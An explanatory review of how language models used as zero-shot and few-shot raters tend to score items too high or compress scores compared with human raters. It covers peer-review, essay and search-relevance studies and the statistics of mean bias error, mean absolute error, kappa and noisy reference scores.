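# Overestimation by language models in zero-shot and few-shot numeric scoring

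## How a language model gives a score, and what counts as too high

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can score almost anything that fits into a prompt, including essays, scientific papers, search results and other models' answers. Teachers, researchers and companies now use these scores where they would once have needed a human rater. In many studies that compare the two, models give higher scores on average than humans do, but many current models give lower scores than humans on school essays.

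Peer review provides a clear example of models scoring too high. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. ICLR had rejected 29 of them, and its human reviewers had given those 29 an average score of 3.65. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the same papers an average of 6.41, Alibaba's Qwen3 gave them 7.86 and Meta's Llama 4 gave them 8.03. The human reviewers had given the accepted papers an average of 5.18, so all three models scored the rejected papers higher, on average, than humans had scored the accepted ones.

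### The task and the prompt

Scoring with a language model takes an item, a scale and an instruction, and returns a number. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, who tested models as graders of high-school mathematics, write the task as a function:

(ŷ, E) = M(P, R, S)

The model M receives a problem P, a reference solution R with a marking scheme, and a student's answer S. It returns a score ŷ and a written explanation E. Researchers call this pointwise scoring. In pairwise comparison, the model only picks the better of two items without scoring either one, so overestimation is mainly a problem for pointwise scoring.

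A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the item to score but no scored examples. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) uses a short one for search results. The prompt describes four grades, from 0 for a passage that has nothing to do with the query to 3 for a passage that contains the exact answer. It then gives the query and the passage, and ends with an instruction to return only a number. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tests 22 models with a prompt that has the same parts but is longer because it includes the official marking guide for American school essays. The model must return a whole number from 1 to 6 and a one-sentence reason.

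A few-shot prompt also contains some items with their correct scores. Prompt text published with *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) uses the same four relevance grades and adds passages already graded by assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one per grade for each of three other queries. For a query about why the United States entered the First World War, the grade-3 example is a passage on the sinking of neutral ships. Besides these examples, the prompt states that 64% of passages in past judging pools received grade 0 and only 6% received grade 3. A plain zero-shot prompt doesn't include this information about how rarely human assessors gave high grades.

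Human scores can also shape a prompt indirectly. Agents4Science was a 2025 conference at which AI systems wrote and reviewed the papers. Its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, repeatedly revised the reviewing instructions to raise the correlation between model scores and human scores on past ICLR papers, as they report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). A high correlation means that the model puts papers in roughly the same order as human reviewers do, but its scores can still be too high or too low overall.

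### From probabilities to a number

The number comes about in the same way as any other text from the model. A language model works with tokens, short strings such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Given everything written so far, it computes a value z, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these values into probabilities that add up to one:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

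Here p_j is the probability that token j comes next, and T is the temperature, which the user can usually choose. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the most likely token. If the prompt ends with "Score:", a model that follows instructions will put most of the probability on digits.

The next step is to turn the probabilities into a single score. Suppose that, for an essay on the 1–6 scale, the model gives "2" a probability of 0.05, "3" 0.45, "4" 0.40 and "5" 0.10. Taking the most probable token gives a 3. Sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, gives a 3 in 45% of runs and a 4 or 5 in 50%. A researcher who can see the probabilities may instead compute the expected value, 0.05 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.55. If a human gave the essay a 3, the most probable token matches the human score and the expected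 value is 0.55 points too high, although both come from the same probabilities.

Studies differ in how they get a score from a model. Rangel and Davalos set the temperature to 0 for their open models, which amounts to taking the most likely token. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, sampled ten times at a temperature of 0.7, discarded any output that was not a number, moved out-of-range numbers to the nearest end of the scale and averaged the rest. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) uses the expected value. It goes down the list of likely tokens until it reaches one that is not a number, and adds up each number times its probability. As written, the formula does not divide by the total probability of the numbers it includes, so any probability on other tokens lowers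 the score a little.

The choice of temperature may have little effect on the average score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 for eleven models that scored essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The average score changed by no more than 9 points on a scale of 1,000.

Models write longer numbers as several tokens, one after another. *Next Token Is Enough* (2025), a paper on models that rate images, gives the example of 3.99, which Qwen2-VL writes digit by digit. The first digit matters most, because a model that starts with 4 instead of 3 and continues with .99 gives a score a full point higher. Users of commercial models often see little of the probability distribution behind each token. One interface examined in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows only the twenty most probable tokens at each position.

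A high probability on a digit is also poor evidence that the digit is correct. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models grade search results. Even when the models wrongly counted a passage as relevant, they gave their chosen label an average probability between 0.87 and 0.99.

Many current models write reasoning before the score, so the probabilities of the score's digits depend on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. Rangel and Davalos measured 62 to 1,862 output tokens per essay, depending on the model, for the same short answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), by contrast, capped Claude Opus 4.7's output at ten tokens, which kept it to a single digit from 0 to 3.

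Nearly all models that people use as raters have gone through post-training. A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Post-training makes the model a more usable rater, but Sato and colleagues found that it also tends to make the model repeat the same few numbers.

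### Reference scores and signed error

A score is too high only in comparison with something. The reference score is the score that a study takes as correct, usually from human raters and sometimes from a measured outcome. The signed error is the difference:

signed error = model score − reference score

A positive value means the model scored too high. For the rejected ICLR papers, the average signed error was +2.76 for GPT-5, +4.21 for Qwen3 and +4.38 for Llama 4. This kind of average is called the mean bias error (MBE), while the mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors regardless of direction. Rangel and Davalos subtract in the same order, as do Yu and colleagues, but the sign has to be checked in every study. Sunkavalli, for example, reports the generosity of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, as +30 in exam points and as −0.38 on a statistical scale of severity, where higher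 values mean harsher scoring.

The reference is often one person's opinion. For search results, *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) counts any departure from the query writer's own label as an error, whether a model or another human makes it, because the person who wrote the query knows best what it meant. But an assessor's standards can change between documents. Alaofi and colleagues describe how a judge may rate a document as very relevant, then see a better one and rate later documents more strictly.

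How large a gap should count as too high depends on how closely human graders agree with each other. Mao and colleagues had a second expert mark 50 of the mathematics answers. The two experts gave the same score to 82% of them and never differed by two points or more. On that test, a model score that is two points too high is therefore further off than any disagreement between the experts, but a one-point gap on a single answer is weak evidence. One-point gaps are stronger evidence if nearly all of them go the same way over hundreds of answers, because disagreements between equally strict graders should roughly cancel out.

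Peer-review studies usually use a panel's average rating as the reference. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compares each model rating with the mean of all human ratings for the paper, rounded to the nearest half point. Averaging reduces the effect of one harsh or generous reviewer, but the result is still an opinion, and another panel might have reached a different one. The same work cites an experiment at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, where outcomes varied significantly depending on which reviewers a paper got.

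"Too high" has a firmer meaning when the reference does not depend on anyone's judgement. In one test in *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026), the people being rated were online workers whose actual performance on set tasks was known. In another, GPT-5-mini rated the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies one at a time, from 1 for the worst fifth of the group to 5 for the best fifth. Each fifth holds 20% of the executives by definition, so the average rating should be 3. The model put 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth, and its average rating was about 3.57. The ratings as a set are certainly too high, even though nobody can say what the correct rating of a particular executive is.

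Some comparisons remain valid even when the human reference scores are doubtful. The human scores for Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays came from practice websites, with no record of who had graded what. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the analysis with the models' average score in place of the human scores. The order of the twelve models from harshest to most lenient stayed the same, as did the 219-point gap between the two extremes. Only human scores can establish the zero point, and therefore whether a model is more lenient than people are.

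### Leniency, severity and central tendency

Researchers described these faults in human raters decades before language models were used for grading. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) define the standard terms from educational measurement in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*. A severe rater scores consistently lower than other raters, and a lenient one consistently higher. A rater with central tendency gives scores near the middle of the scale regardless of the quality of the work, which introduces errors in the scores of the weakest and strongest students.

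The faults often occur together. Rilke and Sliwka summarise a long line of research on staff appraisal, in which supervisors rate employees on five-point scales. Supervisors rarely use the bottom two grades, most often give the middle grade or the one above it, and place many more people in the upper part of the scale than in the lower.

Central tendency can look like leniency if most of the items are weak. A rater who gives everything a 3 on a five-point scale will score a batch one point too high on average if its reference scores average 2, and one point too low if they average 4. The models in Rangel and Davalos's study behaved somewhat like this rater. The 18 open models gave an average of 2.15 to essays that humans had scored 1, and 4.00 to essays that humans had scored 6. This pattern is score compression, but a study that sampled only poor essays would have reported it as overestimation.

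The models' ICLR scores were too high even for the accepted papers. GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama 4 gave these papers averages of 7.29, 7.95 and 8.00, while human reviewers gave them an average of 5.18. Llama 4 and Qwen3 also barely separated the accepted papers from the others, so their scores were compressed as well as too high.

### Where the level of a score matters

Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but much current use of model scores also depends on how high the scores are.

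When grading uses a pass mark, a model that scores too high or too low changes which students pass. Sunkavalli found that, with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, one severe model, Amazon's Nova Lite, failed essays that the human reference passed in 56% of all cases. A lenient model would pass work that should fail.

Developers and researchers also use language models to judge the output of other models, because there is too much for humans to read. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Mao and colleagues point out that reward modelling, which uses scores to train another model, needs calibrated absolute scores, and a judge that scores too high will reward flawed answers.

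Conferences have begun to screen papers this way, using a fixed cut-off to decide which ones go forward. At Agents4Science, papers needed an average score of at least 4.0 from three models, on a scale of 1 to 6, to reach a human expert, and 79 of 253 did. GPT-5 gave an average of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23, so the average paper would have met the cut-off if only Gemini's scores had counted.

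Search engineers use models to label which results are relevant, and use the labels to measure how well a search system works. Alaofi and colleagues note that TREC, a series of search evaluations at NIST, relied on a language model for part of the labeling in 2024. Labels that are too high can make a poor system look good. Yu and colleagues warn that they can also hide differences between systems.

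## What mean bias error shows that mean absolute error hides

Mean bias error (MBE) keeps the sign of each error, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Mean absolute error (MAE) can't show whether a model scores too high or too low because it ignores the signs.

### The formulas

If e_i is the model score minus the reference score on item i, and there are n items, then:

MBE = (1/n) Σ e_i

MAE = (1/n) Σ |e_i|

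MSE = (1/n) Σ e_i²

The mean squared error (MSE) gives large errors more weight, since one error of 2 points counts as much as four errors of 1 point. Many studies report its square root, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), because it is in the same units as the scores. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, traces the argument over squared and absolute errors back two centuries and concludes that neither is better in general. RMSE suits errors that follow a normal distribution, while MAE suits errors whose distribution has a sharper peak and more extreme values. Both discard the sign of each error, so a study that reports only these two does not show whether the model is lenient or severe.

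The order of subtraction in mean bias error (MBE) varies between fields. The US National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* defines mean error as forecast minus observation, the order used here. *Uncertainy's Indices Assessment for Calibrated Energy Models* (Gutiérrez González, Álvarez Colmenares and colleagues, 2019), which compares simulated with measured temperatures in a building, subtracts the simulated value from the measured one, so a model that overestimates gets a negative MBE.

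The absolute value of MBE never exceeds MAE, and the two are equal only when no two errors have opposite signs. The gap between them measures how much positive and negative errors cancel. The average overestimate is (MAE + MBE)/2, counting items that were not overestimated as zero. The average underestimate, calculated the same way, is (MAE − MBE)/2.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reports both measures for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored student essays without seeing any scored examples. For the content of essays by learners of English, scored from 1 to 5, the model had an MBE of +0.02 and an MAE of 0.72. Overestimates contributed 0.37 points to the MAE and underestimates 0.35, and these nearly cancel in the MBE. For phraseology in another collection of essays, the MBE was −1.07 and the MAE was 1.07, so almost every error was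 an underestimate. The content scores are therefore unreliable for a single essay but about right when averaged over a large group, while the phraseology scores are about a point too low in both cases.

MSE splits neatly into a part that comes from bias and a part that doesn't. Write each error as the average error plus a deviation from it, e_i = MBE + (e_i − MBE), then square it and take the average over all items. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero, which leaves:

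MSE = MBE² + variance of the errors

Lecture notes from the University of Washington derive the same result for statistical estimators. Hodson, Over and Foks (2021) argue in *Mean squared error, deconstructed* for splitting MSE into interpretable parts like these when comparing models. They apply the idea to predictions of river flow at 1,021 measuring stations.

Subtracting the mean bias error (MBE) from every score lowers the mean squared error by exactly MBE², but it can raise the mean absolute error (MAE). Suppose a model scores four items correctly and a fifth 5 points too high. Its MBE is +1 and its MAE is 1. After subtracting 1 point from every score, the model is 1 point too low on four items and 4 points too high on the fifth, so the MAE rises to 1.6. An MBE of +1 can come from general overestimation or from a few large errors, so it helps to look at the individual errors before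 correcting the scores.

### Three models with the same mean absolute error

Suppose three models score six items on a scale from 1 to 6. Model A scores every item 1 point above its reference score. Model B alternates between scoring 1 point too high and 1 point too low. Model C gives every item a 3.

| | Reference | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
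| Item 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Item 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Item 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Item 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| **MAE** | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **MBE** | | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **MSE** | | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| **Correlation** | | 1 | 0.73 | undefined |
| **QWK** | | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0 |

The three models have the same MAE. MBE shows that model A is lenient, but it is zero for both B and C, which have quite different faults. MSE is higher for C because two of its errors are 2 points, though a model with large random errors could have the same MSE.

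Model C's pattern of error becomes clear only when the errors are averaged separately at each score level. C is 2 points too high on the item with a reference score of 1, 1 point too high on the next, and right about the two middle items. It is then 1 point too low on the second-strongest item and 2 points too low on the strongest. Model B's errors go up and down instead of falling steadily. On the three weakest items, with reference scores 1, 2 and 3, models A and C both have an MBE of +1, and B has an MBE of +0.33. A researcher who tested only these three items would find A and C equally lenient.

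Pairs like this occur in practice. Kucia and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt, which named the qualities to score but left out the marking guide. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored the same learners' essays for organisation and for content. The MAE was 0.73 for both, and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.39 for both. But the MBE was −0.24 for organisation and +0.18 for content, so on average the model scored organisation too low and content too high. Neither MAE nor QWK shows this difference.

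### How the choice of test items changes the sign

Many models compress scores less completely than model C does. A straight line describes this kind of behaviour roughly:

model score ≈ a + b × reference score

Model A has a = 1 and b = 1, and model C has a = 3 and b = 0. Taking averages on both sides and subtracting the average reference score gives:

MBE ≈ a − (1 − b) × average reference score

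When b is below 1, the model scores weak items too high, or strong items too low, or both. The line goes from too high to too low at a reference score of a / (1 − b), which is 3 when a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. With those values, a test set with an average reference score of 2 gives an MBE of +0.5, and one with an average of 4 gives −0.5, although the model and the prompt are the same. The open models in Rangel and Davalos's essay study followed this pattern.

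Estimates of physical quantities show it on a much larger scale. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 529 Fermi problems to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Fermi problems ask for quantities that people can only estimate, and the true answers here ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. They measured error in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of +2.

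All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a line to each model's errors, leaving out the most extreme quantities, and found that the signed error fell by 0.21 to 0.48 for every additional power of ten in the true answer. The lines typically crossed from overestimation to underestimation at 10^6.3, or about two million. With a slope of −0.3, a line through this point gives an estimate about 20 times too high for a true value of 100.

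A second set of 15 questions asked how many objects were in a container. The true answers ran from 13 to 382, well below two million, and all 14 models tested on them overestimated on average. The researchers point out that 15 questions are too few to establish much by themselves, but the overestimation fits the pattern in the larger test. Someone who had only the second set might conclude that language models overestimate quantities in general.

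However, the line accounted for a median of only 17% of the variation in a model's average error from question to question. The average error on the large set was also positive for all 15 models, clearly so for 10 of them, even though that set contains many quantities above the crossing point. Both a test set's average level and its particular questions can therefore determine the sign of MBE.

The ends of a scale have a similar effect, even for a model whose errors are otherwise random. An item at the bottom of the scale can't get a score that is too low, so any error on it is upward, and likewise any error on an item at the top is downward. This matters most when a large share of the items are at one end, as they are in search.

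In the judging pools described earlier, 64% of passages had the lowest relevance grade, 0, and 6% had the highest, 3. Suppose a model is off by one step on 20% of the passages at each grade. For grades 1 and 2, half of these errors go up and half go down, so they cancel. Errors on grade 0 can only go up, and errors on grade 3 can only go down. The MBE is then 0.2 × (0.64 − 0.06), or about +0.12. The labels are too high on average, but this is because the model is generally inaccurate and the scale has a lower limit. A more accurate model would reduce the bias without being any stricter.

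A study that reports mean bias error should also give the average reference score of its items, and preferably the average error at each score level. Without these, readers can't tell whether two studies disagree about leniency because they tested different models or only because they used different items.

### What correlation and kappa leave out

Many studies measure agreement with human raters by correlation. The usual formula, Pearson's, subtracts the average from each set of scores before comparing them. This removes any constant that a model adds to every score, which is why model A has a perfect correlation of 1. The formula then divides by the spread of each set, which removes any uniform stretching or squeezing. A model that scored every item at 3 plus a tenth of its reference score would also have a correlation of 1, even though it would give almost the same score to everything.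 Model C's correlation is undefined because its scores don't vary.

Gutiérrez González and colleagues make the same point about building simulations, which can have a strong linear relationship with the measured data and still be substantially biased. They suggest using one measure of fit and one of bias. Weather forecasters have long separated the two. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists bias, association and accuracy as separate qualities of a forecast, and treats correlation as a measure of association only.

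QWK is stricter, but it registers a shift only in part. Its usual definition compares the squared disagreements between two raters with those expected by chance, and for numeric scores it can be rewritten as:

QWK = 1 − MSE / (V_m + V_r + MBE²)

Here V_m and V_r are the variances of the model scores and the reference scores. The denominator is the MSE that would result from pairing model scores with reference scores at random. A constant shift increases the MSE, which lowers QWK, but it also increases the denominator, which offsets part of the drop.

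How much a shift lowers QWK depends on how varied the items are. If model scores differ from the reference scores only by a shift of d points, the formula reduces to 2V / (2V + d²), where V is the variance of either set. In the six-item example, V is 1.67, so a shift of 1 point lowers QWK from 1 to 0.77, which is still higher than the 0.73 of model B, which has no bias. In a test set where half the items have a reference score of 3 and half have a 4, V is only 0.25, and the same shift lowers QWK to 0.33. A model can therefore score every item a full point too high and still have a high QWK on a varied test set, and a low QWK doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low.

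### How many reference scores it takes to detect a bias

The MBE in a study is an estimate from a limited number of items, and another sample would give a somewhat different value. If s is the standard deviation of the signed errors, the standard error of the MBE is:

SE = s / √n

A 95% confidence interval for the MBE extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of it. If the interval excludes zero, the data are hard to explain by chance alone. To detect a bias of size d this way, a study needs roughly n = (1.96 × s / d)² items, where s is the standard deviation of the errors. If s is 0.9 points and d is 0.2, it needs about 78 items.

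Seventy-eight items is a minimum, though, because if the true bias is exactly 0.2, about half of all samples of that size will give an MBE below 0.2 and a confidence interval that includes zero. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting the bias needs about 159 items. A bias half as large would require four times as many items in either case.

The standard error describes uncertainty about the average, not about a single score. For single scores, *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, uses the limits of agreement, which are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. With a bias of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9, these limits are −1.56 and +1.96. A study with thousands of items could measure this bias almost exactly, but individual scores would still often be off by more than a point.

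Scoring the same items again doesn't replace scoring new ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič had each model answer each question about 350 times and split the errors into a part shared by all answers to a question and a part that varied between answers. The shared part made up a median of 91% of the variance. Averaging removes only the part that varies, so averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the typical size of the error by a median of just 1.7%. Combining different models didn't help with the overall bias either, because all their biases had the same sign on the large test set.

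Kucia and colleagues worked out directly how many human scores a study needs to detect a bias. For each of 200 combinations of a model, a quality to score, a prompt and a part of a data set, they started with 5 essays. They then used the bootstrap, drawing 10,000 new samples of 5 from these essays with replacement. They computed the MBE of each sample and checked whether the range holding the middle 95% of these values excluded zero. If the range included zero, they added 5 more essays and tried again.

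| Essay collection | Combinations | Median essays needed | 90th percentile | Maximum | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (one overall score) | 20 | 10 | 175.5 | 1,460 | 0 |
| ELLIPSE (six separate qualities) | 120 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0 |
| DREsS (three separate qualities) | 60 | 5 | 176 | 650 | 2 |

A bias takes few essays to detect when the errors are large and consistent. On ELLIPSE, the models typically scored about a point too low on a five-point scale, so a handful of essays is enough to see the direction. The largest number needed was 1,460, for Llama 3.1 70B on ASAP 2.0 with the full marking guide, where the MBE was only −0.05. The standard-error formula gives a similar estimate of about 1,100 essays for this case, using the error spread of roughly 0.86 points implied by the study's other figures.

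The medians of 5 and 10 are still too low to use for planning. If the first five errors all have the same sign, every sample drawn from them has that sign too, so the method detects a bias after only five essays. An unbiased model whose errors are equally likely to go up or down would produce five errors in the same direction one time in 16, and checking again after every five essays makes a false detection more likely. Five essays can reveal a large bias, but they are too few to estimate its size well enough to correct for it.

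With enough items, even a trivial bias becomes statistically detectable. Every overall bias that Kucia and colleagues list for the five models was statistically significant, including the −0.05 on a six-point scale. Whether a bias matters depends on its size and on how people use the scores.

### When the reference scores are noisy

So far we have treated the reference scores as correct. But human scores also contain errors, which can make an accurate model appear to compress scores.

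Suppose the true quality of a set of essays has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and a human rater's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Some of the essays that received a 1 are that weak, but others are somewhat better essays that the rater happened to mark down. Likewise, the essays that received a 5 include some that the rater marked up. The average true quality of each group is therefore closer to 3 than its human score is, an effect called regression to the mean.

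The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the reference scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from true quality:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

In this example it is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If quality and errors follow normal distributions, essays with a human score of 1 have an average true quality of 3 + 0.8 × (1 − 3) = 1.4. A model that gave every essay its true quality as a score would appear 0.4 points too lenient on these essays and 0.4 points too severe on those with a human score of 5. A line fitted to its scores would have b = 0.8, the same as for a model that really compresses its scores.

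Over the whole set the MBE is still zero, because the rater's errors average out. The problem arises when a study uses the human scores to choose items or sort them into groups. Peer-review studies that report rejected papers separately do something close to this, since papers with unlucky reviews are more likely to be rejected. In the ICLR study described earlier, GPT-5 scored the rejected papers 2.76 points higher than the human reviewers did. Regression to the mean may explain a little of that gap, but it would also make an unbiased model score the accepted papers lower than the reviewers did. GPT-5 scored them 2.11 points higher, so noisy reviews can't explain why it scored both groups above the reviewers.

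Noise also affects a simpler test for compression, comparing the spread of the model's scores with the spread of the human scores. Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's scores varied less than human scores for nearly every quality. But human error widens the spread of the human scores, so even a perfect model's scores would vary somewhat less. The researchers list using a single reference score per essay as a limitation because it makes the model's errors hard to separate from legitimate disagreement.

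The Bland–Altman plot, a common tool for comparing two fallible measurements, shows the difference between the two scores against their average instead of against the reference. If both sets of scores contain about the same amount of random error and neither compresses the scale, the plot has no trend. But according to *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, a paper on clinical trials, a trend will appear whenever the two measures have different variances. Scores from one hurried human rater usually contain more random error than scores from a model run at low temperature, so the plot can have a trend that looks like compression even when neither set compresses the scale.

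The right analysis depends on how much error the reference has. *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two...* recommends regressing the differences on the reference when the reference has almost no error. Fermi questions nearly meet this condition because their true answers are mostly facts. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged only 5.5% of the answers in their set as possibly wrong. When both measurements are noisy and one may also compress the scale, the same paper recommends repeated measurements from at least one of them. If each item has two independent human scores, a researcher can group items by the first score and use the second as the reference, so that the first rater's random errors don't affect the comparison.

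### Judging answers right or wrong

Language models often judge whether an answer is right or wrong instead of giving it a grade. The result is a pass rate, the share of answers that the judge accepts. Two properties of the judge determine how far this is from the truth. Sensitivity, q1, is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and specificity, q0, is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the expected pass rate, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it, is:

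p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

The first term covers the correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second covers the incorrect answers that it accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7. If 40% of the answers are correct, this judge accepts 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of all answers.

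MBE and MAE apply here too if an accepted answer counts as 1 and a rejected one as 0. The judge wrongly accepts 18% of all answers and wrongly rejects 4%. The MBE is the difference, +14 percentage points, and the MAE is the sum, 22 points. Many studies report the MAE as a judge's error rate, but it doesn't show whether the pass rate is too high.

The formula has the same form as the straight line for graded scores, with a = 1 − q0 and b = q0 + q1 − 1. For this judge a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, so the crossing point is 0.3 / (1 − 0.6), or 75%. Lee and colleagues show that the pass rate is too high when the true accuracy is below this point and too low when it is above. If 90% of the answers were correct, the same judge would accept only 84%. A judge with fixed error rates can therefore overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones, which makes the difference between them look smaller. An improvement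 from 40% to 50% correct would raise the pass rate only from 54% to 60%.

The slope b is also called Youden's J, and Fiedler measured it for two judges on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. For mathematics, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the answers. For biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. With a J of 0.09, a real improvement of 10 percentage points would raise the pass rate by about one point.

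J can differ between the models under test, so comparing their pass rates doesn't cancel the errors. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but Mistral Large's raw judgements gave a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. Asking the judge to pick the better of two answers doesn't avoid the problem, because the same formula applies to win rates, with θ as the share of cases in which humans prefer the first model. Some estimators use human labels to correct this bias, but their results become less stable as J falls.

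## Peer review, search relevance and health: models compared with human raters

Most of the evidence on overestimation comes from studies that compare model scores with human scores of the same items. In peer review, search and health, models usually score higher on average than human raters, sometimes by more than three points on a ten-point scale. But some recent models score lower than humans, and the same model can score higher than humans in one study and close to them in another.

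### Peer review

Machine-learning conferences are easy to study because many publish their reviews and scores on OpenReview. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) collected 28,033 papers from the site and had nine open models score papers out of 10 from their full text. The models' average scores ranged from 7.56 to 8.98, while most human scores were between 3 and 7.

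The mean absolute error ranged from 2.13 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 3.38 for Llama 3.3 70B. Akella and colleagues describe the bias as an overestimate of 3 to 5 points, but that can't be the range of the models' averages over all papers, because a model's mean bias error can't exceed its mean absolute error.

All nine models were least accurate on weak papers. Their MAE was about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans had scored 3 or lower, and 0.55 to 1.02 on those they had scored 7 or higher. The researchers conclude that the models do reasonably well on strong papers, but a program that gave every paper an 8 would show the same pattern. It would be at least 5 points off on the weak papers and within about a point on most of the strong ones.

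In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers had given clear rejections an average score of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear accepts 6.8. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, working from the text alone, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Compared with the human reviewers, they therefore overestimated the clear rejections by about 3.7 points and the clear accepts by about 0.3. Adding the papers' figures raised Qwen2.5-VL's scores by another 0.5 to 0.9 points, which took them further from the human scores in every group.

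Models that vary their scores more can still overrate weak papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* compares GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The model's average score was 6.86 and the human average was 5.70, an MBE of +1.16. The model's scores were 2.48 points too high for ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 and 0.34 points too low for those with an average of 7.5.

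The rating scale accounts for some of that last figure. ICLR allowed only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 that year, so a model could not give a 7. Of the papers that human reviewers scored 7.5 on average, GPT-5-mini gave about two thirds a higher score, in practice an 8. The rest got a 6 or lower, and these drops of at least 1.5 points outweighed the half-point gains.

The same researchers then checked how many papers would be accepted on GPT-5-mini's scores alone. They used a cut-off of 5.0, which at least 95% of the papers accepted as posters had met on their human scores. Of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected, 479 met it on the model's scores. Some of the 479 would probably have met it on their human scores too, because a cut-off low enough to admit nearly all accepted papers also admits some rejected ones.

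Some models rate papers higher than human reviewers do, while others rate them lower. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same reviewing instructions, with each conference's own rating scale, for 898 papers from ICLR 2023, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2022. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings were 1.50, 1.81 and 2.43 points above the human reviewers' at the three conferences, respectively. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated papers 0.45 points lower than the human reviewers at ICLR 2023 and 0.54 lower at ICLR 2025, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini gave lower ratings than they did at all three.

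Among the other models, three versions of Google's Gemini and two of Qwen were lenient in every research area at ICLR 2023. GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two older OpenAI models were lenient in some areas and severe in others. A model's age doesn't explain the difference, since the lenient Qwen3.5-9B and the severe GPT-5.4 came out within days of each other in March 2026.

A model can have a small average gap and still disagree with human raters on individual papers. In neuroscience and in AI safety and fairness, where several models had some of their smallest average gaps, scores for individual papers ranged from about 2 points below the human average to 4 points above it. Scoring more harshly also doesn't make a model better at picking out strong papers. GPT-5.4-mini scored at least 99% of the papers at each conference below 8, while Llama 3.3 70B scored at least 93% at 8 or higher,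 so both models' scores would be almost useless for finding papers worth an 8.

The prompt also affects the scores. GPT-5-mini reviewed ICLR 2023 papers in both studies. It gave half of the papers an 8 in the earlier study, but gave only about 21% an 8 or more in the test by Li and colleagues.

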